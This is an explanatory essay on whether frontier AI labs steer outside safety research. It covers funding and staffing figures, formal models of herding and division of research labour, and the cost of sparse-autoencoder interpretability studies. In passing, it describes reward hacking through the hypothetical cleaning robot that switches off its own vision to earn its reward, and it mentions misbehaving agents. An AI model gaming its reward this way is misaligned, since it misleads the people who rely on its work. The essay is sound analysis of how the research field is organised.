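# Do frontier AI labs set the agenda of outside safety research?

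## What does it mean for AI labs to set the agenda of outside safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of it is technical, such as work on whether a model will behave in use as it did in testing, and some concerns policy and governance. The companies that develop the most capable models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, do much of the technical work. They also publish results, release tools, list problems they would like solved, give grants and hire people. Independent researchers and those at universities, nonprofits and government institutes study many of the same problems.

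The labs may have caused that overlap by setting the agenda, meaning that outside researchers would have studied something else without them. Or the two groups may have arrived at the same questions independently because they face the same technology. A *lab* here is a company that develops frontier AI models, and an *outside researcher* is a safety researcher who is not employed by one.

### Labs, outsiders and funders

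Safety teams make up a small part of the labs. Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 per cent, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. The count is imprecise because it uses no common definition of safety work, and it combines a team of two or three at xAI with one of about 200 at OpenAI.

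Outside researchers are harder to count, because many work in university departments that do not use the word "safety". Organisations devoted to AI safety had very roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, including those in policy work. This figure includes some lab teams and misses many academics. Academic safety research is growing fast. Safety papers rose from well under 1 per cent of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to about 8 per cent in 2026, and only about a quarter of these safety papers show a clear tie to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In China, too, the research groups cluster at universities. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the consultancy Concordia AI counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

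Funders stand between labs and outside researchers, and the largest by far is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient gave about $409 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026, some of it for catastrophic risks other than AI. That is more than half of the total for all funders in the bulletin's summary table in both years, which is roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money appears in more than one row.

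The funders are not wholly separate from the labs. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no safety grants in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of other large donors also depends on AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of grants to the stock-market listings of AI companies. Stan also notes that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated misbehaving OpenAI agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. One exception is the Astralis Foundation, which planned to mobilise around $100 million in 2026 and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

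### How the work moved towards the companies

AI safety research began outside companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and to a few academics, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Most other academics considered the subject fringe. In the early 2010s, DeepMind and similar organisations gave people who took AI safety seriously more resources and research time than a university could.

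An early agenda for the field dates from the middle of this shift. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five research problems and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- *Negative side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- *Reward hacking*: the robot earns its reward for a mess-free office by switching off its own vision.
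- *Scalable oversight*: the robot must learn what to throw away, although its owners can answer only a few questions about it.
- *Safe exploration*: the robot tries out mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: habits that were safe in the office turn out to be dangerous on a factory floor.

Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. They said they chose problems that were ready for experiments and relevant to current systems, because they thought that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative. They also said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but left all of it out of the list.

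Since then, the models that researchers study have moved into industry, as well as the researchers themselves. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts industry's share of notable AI models in 2024 at 90 per cent. According to the magazine Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that work can feel less relevant to researchers who have no access to the models. Frazier's *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026) describes labs drawing professors and students out of universities. Safety researchers who leave a lab lose access to its unreleased models, which they can't buy elsewhere.

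### Agenda-setting, herding, steering and independence

*Agenda-setting* means causing others to study a problem they would not otherwise have chosen, or to frame it in a way they otherwise would not have. If a doctoral student would have worked on reward hacking even if no lab had ever mentioned it, then no lab set that student's agenda, however many lab papers the thesis cites.

Labs can set an agenda through *herding*, in which people choose a problem because others have chosen it and give their own judgement less weight or none. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) quotes a policy manager at a nonprofit describing the attitude that encourages this: "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about". The manager thought this attitude was very problematic. But deference can be rational, because a lab's choice can carry real information. In an *information cascade*,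 each newcomer rationally ignores private evidence and copies earlier choices.

*Steering* works through incentives such as cheap tools, money, jobs or access, whatever the researcher believes about the problem. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models. The credits were for safety research on models with *open weights*, whose developers publish the parameters for download so that outsiders can inspect and modify them. The company named some directions it found promising and deliberately left the list open. An applicant might think a quite different question matters more and still propose work on one of those directions. This applicant would reconsider the topic when the credits ran out, whereas someone who herds would reconsider on learning that the lab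 had picked it for poor reasons.

A lab can influence the topic of a project, its method or its framing. For example, *interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has attributed the surge of interest in one branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. If Hendrycks is right, Anthropic has influenced which topic researchers choose. Another researcher might choose interpretability independently but use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features, which people can often interpret. If the researcher uses one because a lab has published some ready to use, the lab has influenced only the method.

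The best example of framing is the 2016 list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected, and they sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. This treats accidents as engineering faults and leaves less room to ask who decided to deploy the system or who bore the harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases and looked for what the existing frameworks failed to address. Although its purpose was critical, it still used the older paper's categories. A count of papers by topic would group the two together.

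*Independence*, which differs from all of these, is the ability to choose a question, study it and publish the answer without needing the consent or favour of the party being studied. A tenured professor with an open-weight model and enough computing power can be entirely independent and still take every topic from Anthropic's blog. A nonprofit that needs a lab's permission to test an unreleased model is not independent in this sense, but it may have picked its question years before the lab took any interest in it.

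The two do overlap in places. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how researchers are losing access to technology companies' data, which threatens even rudimentary independent work, and outsiders soon drop questions they cannot study. Dependence can also affect which projects people choose before a lab has refused anything. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications shaped which projects staff would take on, since few people want to spend time on a paper that may never be cleared. The employee was describing OpenAI's own staff, but outsiders who need a lab's approval to publish have the same reason to avoid such projects.

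### Four explanations for a shared topic

Suppose a lab and a dozen university groups all work on the same problem. The university groups may have copied the lab, or incentives may have steered them to the problem. The lab and the groups may also have reached it separately through a *common cause*, such as a new model behaviour. Or the lab may have taken up an idea from outside researchers, and perhaps hired them.

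This last possibility is easy to forget when the lab's paper is the famous one. Amodei and colleagues noted that others had already informally discussed a version of the side-effects problem as "low impact agents", and they presented reward hacking as a generalisation of the older "wireheading" problem, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. Researchers also move between labs and outside organisations. Paul Christiano, the Berkeley author, later worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and then became head of safety at a US government institute, so it is not obvious whether his ideas count as a lab's or an outsider's.

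Each explanation leads one to expect different traces.

| Explanation | Timing | Citations | Stated reasons | After the lab drops the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders copy labs | Outside work follows the lab's announcement | Outside papers start from the lab's paper | The lab's interest is itself the argument | Outsiders leave too, even without new evidence against the topic |
| Incentives steer outsiders | Outside work follows a grant call, tool release or hiring round | Papers use the lab's tools and acknowledge its credits or access | Feasibility, funding, career prospects | Work lasts as long as the money and tools do |
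| A common cause moves both | Both start soon after the same event, in either order | Both cite the event, and seldom each other at first | The event and why it matters | Little changes while the underlying fact holds |
| Labs take up outside ideas | Outside work comes first | Lab papers cite outsiders or list them as authors | Outsiders' reasons predate the lab's interest | Outsiders who were not hired away carry on |

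None of these signs is fully reliable. Timing is hard to judge because a publication date is weak evidence of when work began. According to Transformer, many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends inside the labs, so an outsider can hear of a project long before the paper appears and even publish first. The labs' public record is also too incomplete to settle who started first when the difference is a few months. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Commenters objected that labs publish little of their work on improving frontier models, and that the count had missed safety posts on a second Anthropic site.

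Researchers cite a paper out of habit or because it is well known, as well as because they drew on it. A researcher who reached a problem alone will still cite the best-known paper on it, so two researchers who took up the problem for the same reason can look as if one copied the other. Citations can also omit relevant outside work. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods, and where that is so, the newcomers' papers don't cite the earlier versions.

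Researchers' stated reasons are useful, but people seldom write in a paper that they chose a topic because it was funded. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe came close in 2024, when they wrote of mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Sincere answers are also limited as evidence, because a person can sincerely hold a view they got from a lab. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 to answer from their own view of the world without deferring to others. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, tests of models from the outside, and governance. Asked about the field's mistakes, they often named insularity and too little independent thought. The sample was small and not representative, but even a perfect sample would not show whether these views came from labs.

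Outsiders' behaviour after a lab leaves a topic is probably the most telling sign of its influence, because the possible explanations differ most there. But the lab's reason for leaving matters. If it published a disappointing result and then stopped, outsiders using their own judgement might stop too, which would look just like herding. A departure unrelated to the topic's merits, such as one caused by a reorganisation or a commercial deadline, is a better test. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind has announced that it is pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. How much we can learn from outsiders' response depends on why it is doing so.

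Most of the available evidence consists of counts, which are not enough to apply any of these tests. For example, Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects on offer in December 2026 or shortly before at four programmes that train new safety researchers, and labelled each by theme. Garg treats every project as a bet by its mentor, so the tally shows which themes mentors are betting on. But the tally could be the same whether the mentors had all copied Anthropic, grantmakers had paid for the work, one striking result had persuaded everybody, or the labs had hired the people who first had the ideas. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says there is evidence that industry's dominance has already affected the focus of safety research, but a change in topics is not enough to support that claim either.

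The explanations can also all apply to one topic. For example, a lab might report an odd behaviour in its new model, which gives everyone a reason to study it. The lab then offers credits for that work, some students join because the subject is fashionable, and a year later the lab hires the best of them and adopts their method. The first step is hard to classify because the behaviour is a common cause, but the lab built the model and decided who could examine it. By the definition above, the lab set the agenda to the extent that outsiders would have studied something else if it had kept the model to itself, whether or not it meant to influence anyone.

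## Why would well-informed researchers all choose the same problem?

Researchers can crowd onto one problem even when each is well informed, thinks carefully and is free to choose. Economists and philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of how this happens and when it is a mistake. The models come from studies of investors, doctors and scientists in general, so they can show that a mechanism is possible but not that it has operated in AI safety. The numbers in the worked examples below are only illustrative.

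### Information cascades

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagined 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person, who has a tip for B, can infer the first person's tip from that choice. The two tips cancel out, so she relies on the initial 51 per cent and chooses A too. She would have chosen A whatever her tip was, so her choice gives the people behind her no new information. They reason as she did, and all 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee suggested that researchers who take up a "hot" topic may be doing the same thing.

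*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a version in which it is easy to calculate how often the crowd goes wrong. Suppose researchers choose in turn between two directions, X and Y, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each researcher privately forms a judgement that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each can see which directions earlier researchers chose, but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

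Say that X is in fact better. Ana chooses first and follows her own judgement. Ben can work out her judgement from her choice. If his own agrees with it, he joins her. If it doesn't, the two judgements cancel out and he tosses a coin. The possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| Ana's judgement | Ben's judgement | Both choose X | Both choose Y | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
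| Right | Wrong | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.21 |

Carla chooses next. If Ana and Ben split, their choices cancel out, and Carla is in the position Ana was in. Suppose instead that they both chose Y, but Carla's own judgement favours X. Ana and Ben both choose the better direction with probability 0.595 and the worse one with probability 0.195. Carla therefore weighs 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.179 for Y against 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.137 for X, which makes Y about 57 per cent likely to be better. She chooses Y against her own judgement. Everyone after her has the same evidence and also chooses Y.

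Each time a pair splits, the next pair starts afresh, so only pairs that agree affect the outcome. The chance that the field settles on the wrong direction is 0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 per cent. That is only slightly better than the 30 per cent error rate of one researcher deciding alone. If 25 researchers instead decided independently and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

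Suppose a lab chooses first and publicly, and everyone knows its judgement is right 80 per cent of the time. An outside researcher who disagrees, and whose own judgement is right 70 per cent of the time, weighs 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the lab's choice against 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the alternative, and follows the lab. Everyone else does the same, so the whole field is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that, in their two-signal model, everyone follows the first person to choose whenever that person is the best informed, however small the advantage.

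In this example, the lab's lead cuts the error from 25 to 20 per cent, but a vote among just five independent outsiders would cut it to 16 per cent. If the lab were right only 71 per cent of the time, outsiders would still follow it, and the error would rise to 29 per cent. The field would do better with a slightly less accurate lab, right 69 per cent of the time, because outsiders would trust their own judgement a little longer and the error would be about 20 per cent.

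Even the benefit of the 80 per cent lab depends on how researchers settle ties. If torn researchers follow their own judgement instead of tossing a coin, the field without a leader is wrong only about 16 per cent of the time, and the lab's lead raises that rate. So whether a field gains by following a lab depends on how much outsiders collectively know and how readily they act on it, as well as on how much the lab knows.

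Once a cascade has begun, the groups that join it add no evidence for their choice. A newcomer who finds a hundred groups working on X has learned only from the choices of the pair who started the cascade, and should be about 75 per cent confident in X before considering their own private judgement. Someone who treats the hundred groups as independent endorsements will be far too confident.

Because cascades rest on little evidence, they are also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that one piece of public information can break a long-standing cascade even if it is weaker than a single person's private judgement. Crowds can also switch without good reason. In one of their examples, the better option had a 5 per cent chance of changing, but the crowd had a more than 9 per cent chance of switching. A sudden shift in what researchers work on is therefore weak evidence that the facts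 have changed.

Their medical example is tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, the rate in some regions was half the national average and in others three times as high, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. That pattern fits a cascade, but it also fits doctors learning the habits of their teachers.

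### How research differs from the cascade model

Several of these assumptions fail in research. For example, researchers publish results, which give everyone new evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when people whose private judgements are right 75 per cent of the time also receive occasional public evidence. Without that evidence, the crowd was choosing the right option 81 per cent of the time by the 1,000th person. An average of one public release per 1,000 people raised this to 86 per cent, and ten releases raised it to 98 per cent. A field that publishes constantly releases evidence more often than that, so it should do better still.

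But this calculation assumes that evidence keeps arriving whatever people choose. In research, most of the evidence about a direction comes from the people who work on it. If everyone works on X, they may eventually discover that X is disappointing, but they will learn little about whether Y would have been better, so they are more likely to find out that they overrated X than that they underrated Y.

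Researchers can also divide their time between topics. A professor can spend four days a week on the popular topic and one on a private hunch, and colleagues can infer the hunch from that split. Banerjee expected that people who could vary the size of their investment would reveal more of what they knew, which would make herding less likely. The economists Chari and Kehoe, who study herding in financial markets, found that herds disappear from such models when investments can be of any size, but return if people can also choose when to act. Researchers can usually choose when to start on a topic, and many of their choices are hard to divide, since a doctoral student, for example, usually has to write a thesis on one subject.

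The model's most clearly false assumption is that people see each other's choices but not the reasons for them. Researchers write papers, give talks and argue. If Ana and Ben told Carla what they had found and how sure they were, she could add her own evidence to theirs, and so could everyone after her. When people in the model share their evidence like this, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes the crowd's direction. For the same reason, a lab that explains in detail why it thinks a problem is important does less harm to outsiders' judgement than a lab that just announces a new team. But papers tend to explain a result much more fully than the decision to look for it, so some of the cascade problem remains.

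Finally, the independent vote overstates how accurate outside researchers would be if they ignored each other's choices. They read the same papers and talk to the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the time all 25 voters rely on one source, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. Their majority would then be wrong about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent if they always judged independently. Forbidding researchers to look at what others choose would therefore do little for a field whose members already share their sources.

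### Copying to protect a reputation

Ana, Ben and Carla all want to find the better direction. Other people may copy to look competent, and better evidence does less to prevent that. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models company managers who care about their reputation in the job market. These managers sometimes imitate one another's investments and ignore substantial private information, which is rational for each manager but bad for society.

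In the model, able managers receive useful information and poor managers receive noise, but nobody knows which managers are able, not even the managers themselves. Able managers tend to see the same things, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Contradicting a colleague therefore raises the suspicion that at least one of the two is a poor manager, while a manager who agrees and turns out wrong can hope that an able one would have made the same mistake.

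Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding does not generally depend on this correlation between able people's errors, although Scharfstein and Stein believed it did. Suppose an investment already looks more likely than not to succeed, and a colleague's decision to invest makes it look better still. A manager with unfavourable private information still expects the investment to succeed. Since managers gain credit for having had accurate information, this manager does best by investing, as if the private information had been favourable. The correlation only strengthens this tendency.

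Similarly, if a doctoral student works on a lab's topic and it fails, respected researchers will have made the same mistake, but if the student's own idea fails, people may conclude that the student has poor judgement. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a later model of company decisions, implies that people with high reputations herd less because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. If that carries over to research, junior researchers are the most likely to copy others, and they will also decide what the field studies in ten years.

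These models assume that employers eventually find out whether an investment paid off. In AI safety, it may take many years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile. Until then, employers may judge researchers partly by whether respected people agree with them, which would probably make the pressure to conform stronger than in these models.

### Dividing researchers between directions

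Even if everyone knows which research direction is better, it can be a mistake for everyone to take it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to discover the structure of a molecule by one of two methods. They all agreed that X-ray photographs were more likely to work than guesswork and model-building, so each sensibly chose X-rays. The community never found the structure, because only guesswork and model-building would have worked.

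Kitcher modeled a method's chance of success with *n* people working on it as *p*(1 − *e*^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort and *k* is how quickly the chance of success approaches *p* as people are added. Each new person raises the chance by less than the one before.

To see the effect, take 20 researchers, a favourite with a success chance of 0.6(1 − *e*^(−*n*/5)) and a long shot with a success chance of 0.3(1 − *e*^(−*n*/5)). Assume that whether one succeeds has no bearing on the other. If all 20 work on the favourite, its chance of success is 0.6 × (1 − *e*^(−4)), or about 59 per cent. With 14 on the favourite and 6 on the long shot, their chances are 56.4 and 21.0 per cent. Both fail with probability 0.436 × 0.790 = 0.345, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent. Other ways of dividing the 20 give the following results:

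| On the favourite | On the long shot | Favourite succeeds | Long shot succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 19 | 1 | 58.7% | 5.4% | 60.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 65.2% |
| 14 | 6 | 56.4% | 21.0% | 65.5% |
| 13 | 7 | 55.5% | 22.6% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 64.4% |

The 20th researcher to join the favourite raises its chance of success by only about a quarter of a percentage point, but could give the long shot a 5 per cent chance by working on it alone. Any split from 10–10 to 15–5 is within about a percentage point of the best, so a field can get most of the benefit without planning its division of labour precisely.

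More surprisingly, Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this division without any planning. Suppose that when a method succeeds, one of the researchers working on it wins a prize, and each of them is equally likely to win. If all 20 work on the favourite, each has a 2.9 per cent chance of a prize, but the first to switch to the long shot has a 5.4 per cent chance. Researchers will keep switching until the split is 15–5, which is almost as good as the best possible. Selfish researchers can therefore serve the field better than high-minded ones who all choose the method most likely to work.

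Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly defended the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. Strevens saw this priority rule as a way to spread researchers efficiently among research programmes. Banerjee had also noticed that academia rewards being first, and found that such a reward delays herding. A modest reward delays it only slightly, because people still abandon their own information once enough others have made the same choice.

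This mechanism depends on the prize being worth the same in both directions. Suppose that a lab doubles the value of a success on the favourite, for example by hiring the winner. Staying on the favourite with everyone else is now worth as much as a 5.9 per cent chance of an ordinary prize, compared with 5.4 per cent for switching to the long shot. Nobody switches, anyone already on the long shot returns to the favourite, and the field's chance of success falls from 65 to 59 per cent. The researchers still know the true odds, but the lab's reward for work it values stops competition from spreading them across both directions.

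Spreading out is not always best. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* argues that parallel projects are not necessarily wasteful, but allows that one project may be best if research has strong enough increasing returns. Kitcher considered methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. If a field has too few people to exhaust even one such method, he argued, it should put everyone on the best one. If it has enough people for two, it can still get stuck on one, because one person who switches to the other achieves nothing. Kitcher's remedy was a head of laboratory who can move a whole group at once. AI safety is a small field, so concentration may be right for work that needs large teams, but this does little to justify crowding in work that one or two people can do.

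The researchers in Kitcher's model also know each direction's chance of success and how many people are working on it. Kitcher admitted that this was an idealisation and defended it as a stand-in for scientists' rough sense that a method has too many people or too few. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised both Kitcher's and Strevens's models. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg prefers to picture research as a landscape whose shape scientists learn only by exploring. That seems closer to AI safety, where researchers disagree about which directions have any chance of working.

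The priority rule has another drawback. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that it systematically discourages people from repeating each other's studies, because there is little credit for coming second. So competition for credit may spread researchers across topics and still leave important results unchecked. If a lab reports that a safety method works, the field may need several groups to test the same claim, and some overlap with the lab's agenda would then be useful.

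### Can researchers communicate too much?

Although sharing reasons and evidence can stop the cascade, a community that shares everything can, under some conditions, do worse than one that shares less. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between an established option with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. Each scientist tries whichever option currently looks better, then shares the results with their contacts.

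Suppose the new option is better but does badly in its first few trials. If every scientist hears about these results at once, they may all drop it, leaving nobody to produce the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, news of the bad results spreads slowly, and some people keep testing the new option long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman found that less connected communities were more reliable in some contexts but slower to reach agreement.

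This failure differs from a cascade because Zollman's scientists see each other's actual results, and they go wrong by all responding to the same unlucky ones. In AI safety, the analogous danger would be everyone giving up on a method at the same time because a prominent lab got a disappointing early result. A later section covers whether anything like this, or like a cascade, happened with sparse autoencoders.

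Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) challenged the idea that Zollman's result is a guide to policy. They varied the numbers in the model and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, meaning that the two options are almost equally good, each study is small and there are few researchers. Otherwise, it just slows learning. They concluded that only results that hold across many versions of such a model should inform advice, and that cutting communication is poor advice.

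Their objection is a convincing argument against restricting communication. It is hard to know whether AI safety falls inside the narrow range where Zollman's effect appears, and slow learning is harmful when the technology is changing quickly. But Zollman's explanation of how a good option can disappear does not depend on that remedy. A field could share every result immediately and still pay a few people to continue with a method that looks second-best. Kitcher thought that geology benefited in this way in the 1920s and 1930s, when most geologists thought continental drift physically impossible and a few, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea.

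The timing of communication may matter as well as the amount. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which groups of people searched for good solutions to a problem. Groups whose members always saw each other's answers explored too little and found the best solution less often, although everyone benefited when somebody found it. Groups whose members saw each other's answers only every third round did best, because they explored separately and then copied what worked. In Banerjee's model, too, the crowd can do better if the first few people choose before they see anyone else's choice.

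### How a funder can change a field without changing anyone's mind

In all the models so far, individuals respond to evidence or rewards. A field can also shift without any researcher changing what they do. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) used the history of medicine and a formal model to show how industry funding can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual in it.

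The argument requires that researchers already differ in their methods and that the scientific system rewards merit. A company looks for researchers whose usual methods tend to give results that suit it, and funds them without asking them to change anything. The money lets them do more studies and publish more, so they win better positions and train more students, who learn their methods. Other researchers keep their own methods but have less influence on the next generation.

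Holman and Bruner's medical case concerns drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers sincerely believed that if a drug suppressed the irregular beats, it would probably save lives, and companies had good reason to fund their work. A large trial later found that some of these drugs increased deaths. Because some researchers already used a measure of success that suited the companies, the companies had not needed to persuade anyone to adopt it.

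Selection can work quickly. Suppose half the researchers in a field use a method that a funder likes, and funding lets each of them train two successors while each of the others trains one. The favoured method's share rises from 50 per cent to 67 per cent after one generation, 80 per cent after two and 89 per cent after three. If a generation is a four-year doctorate, three generations take twelve years. In a field that trains people through programmes lasting a few months, the same change could take much less time.

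AI safety can come to consist largely of people who find a lab's questions interesting, even if the lab attaches no conditions to its grants, researchers propose their own projects, and the lab honestly funds what it thinks is the best work. The usual defence of industry money, that researchers chose their projects freely, therefore misses part of the problem. Surveys of researchers' motives would not detect this effect, because everyone would sincerely report having chosen freely. To detect it, one would have to compare the applicants a funder supported with those it turned down, and see which of them were still in the field some years later.

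Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding, the obvious remedy, can make the bias worse without further safeguards. A funder with no stake in the results will still want to support productive researchers. If it judges productivity by publications, it will favour the people whom industry money has already made productive, and so reinforce the company's choice of whom to fund.

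## How do released models, tools and lists of open problems steer outside work?

A company can also influence what a field studies without choosing anyone to fund. If it gives away an expensive tool, projects that use the tool become much cheaper for everyone, while the cost of other projects stays the same.

Suppose a doctoral student has twelve months and is choosing between two questions, P and Q. Each would take ten months of building tools and two months of study, so she has time for only one. She picks P, which she thinks is twice as important. Then a lab publishes the tools for Q. With them she could answer Q and five similar questions in the same twelve months, so she switches. She still thinks P is more important than Q, and the lab's interest in Q may not have influenced her. The switch may even be good for the field, since six answers can be worth more than one answer to a question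 twice as important. But P goes unstudied, and her publication record doesn't show that.

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. Their central methods were decades old before graphics chips, which companies had designed for video games, made it practical to train large networks. Those companies were not trying to favor one approach to AI research, whereas a lab that releases a research tool usually has a view about what people should do with it.

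### What one interpretability study costs

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is about what fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower data, changes inside a language model. Its technical background covers sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released.

At any point inside the model, its activity on each token (a word or part of one) is a list of numbers, **x**. An SAE turns this into a much longer list of feature strengths, **f**, and then tries to rebuild the original:

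**f**(**x**) = σ(W_enc **x** + b_enc)

**x̂** = W_dec **f**(**x**) + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets weak features to zero, and training finds the values of the W and b terms that minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**f**(**x**)‖₀

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt list, and the right-hand term adds a penalty λ for every nonzero feature. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate rebuilt list. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can recognise, so that they can see which features became stronger or weaker after fine-tuning.

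*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes what it took Google DeepMind to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its open-weight model Gemma 2. For one SAE at one point in the 9-billion-parameter version, the team typically recorded the model's activity on 8 billion tokens, which filled about 110 terabytes. Eight of Google's AI chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, so training one SAE would take about 24 hours.

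A well-equipped university group could manage that. But fine-tuning may change any part of the model, and this version has 42 layers, with three points of interest in each. Covering them all with a single value of λ means training 126 SAEs, which would take about four months on the same eight chips. The whole Gemma Scope project used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 22 petabytes of data.

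| Step | Working alone | With the release |
|---|---|---|
| Record activity to train on | About 110 terabytes for each point in the model | Already done |
| Train one SAE | About a day on eight chips, for each value of λ | Download it |
| Cover every layer | About four months on the same chips | Included |
| Check the SAEs' quality | Design and run the tests | Published results to start from |
| Look through the features | Build a viewer | Browser demo and tutorial |
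| Design the study and interpret the results | The researcher's own work | The researcher's own work |

Researchers can load one of the newer SAEs with a few lines of code from Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page. Using released SAEs instead of training new ones saves a modest amount of work in a study of a single layer and an enormous amount in one that needs the whole model. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to make whole-model studies easier because they thought more ambitious work, such as tracing a computation from layer to layer, needed a complete set of SAEs.

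The saving has a drawback in this study. Google DeepMind trained most of the 2024 SAEs on the model as it was before fine-tuning for chat. When Lieberum and colleagues used them on the chat version, they worsened the model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs made for that version did, but they reconstructed its internal activity less faithfully. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next word. If so, someone who relies on the ready-made SAEs could miss the features that fine-tuning added. Google DeepMind later released SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3, which helps people who study those versions but not someone who has fine-tuned the model in a new way.

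The 2026 fine-tuning study takes up a question that both Gemma Scope papers list as an open problem. Google DeepMind did not come up with the question, since the 2024 list cites an earlier paper on it by Jain and colleagues, so the study is not clear evidence of agenda-setting. The Gemma Scope release more likely influenced the study's choice of method, and perhaps of model.

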